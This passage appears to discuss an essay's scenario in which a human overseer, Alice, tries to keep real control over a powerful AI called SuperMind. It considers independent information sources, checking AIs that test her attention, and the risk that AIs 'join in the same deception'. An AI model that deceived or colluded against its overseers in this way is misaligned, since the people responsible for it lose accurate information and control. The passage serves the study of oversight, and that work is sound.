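Alice would also need information that does not pass through SuperMind. This would be hard to get in the essay's world, where AI controls most of what people learn about events outside their own lives. The other company's AIs would help only if their makers, training and incentives were different enough from SuperMind's that they would not make the same mistakes or join in the same deception. People who live near the mountain could tell Alice what the project has done to their water supply, if she can hear from them directly.

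Even with a perfectly obedient SuperMind, Alice's decisions would add nothing if she approved whichever plan Bob presented best. The checking AIs could test this by occasionally having Bob present a plan with an effect she has said she would never accept, and recording whether she notices. If she does, she has some control over what the company is for and what it may do to people, though none over how it works.

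The essay notes that Alice could neglect her job for a long time while the AIs kept everything running well, but that the system would eventually fail if everyone did. So years of good results would not show that she was still in control.
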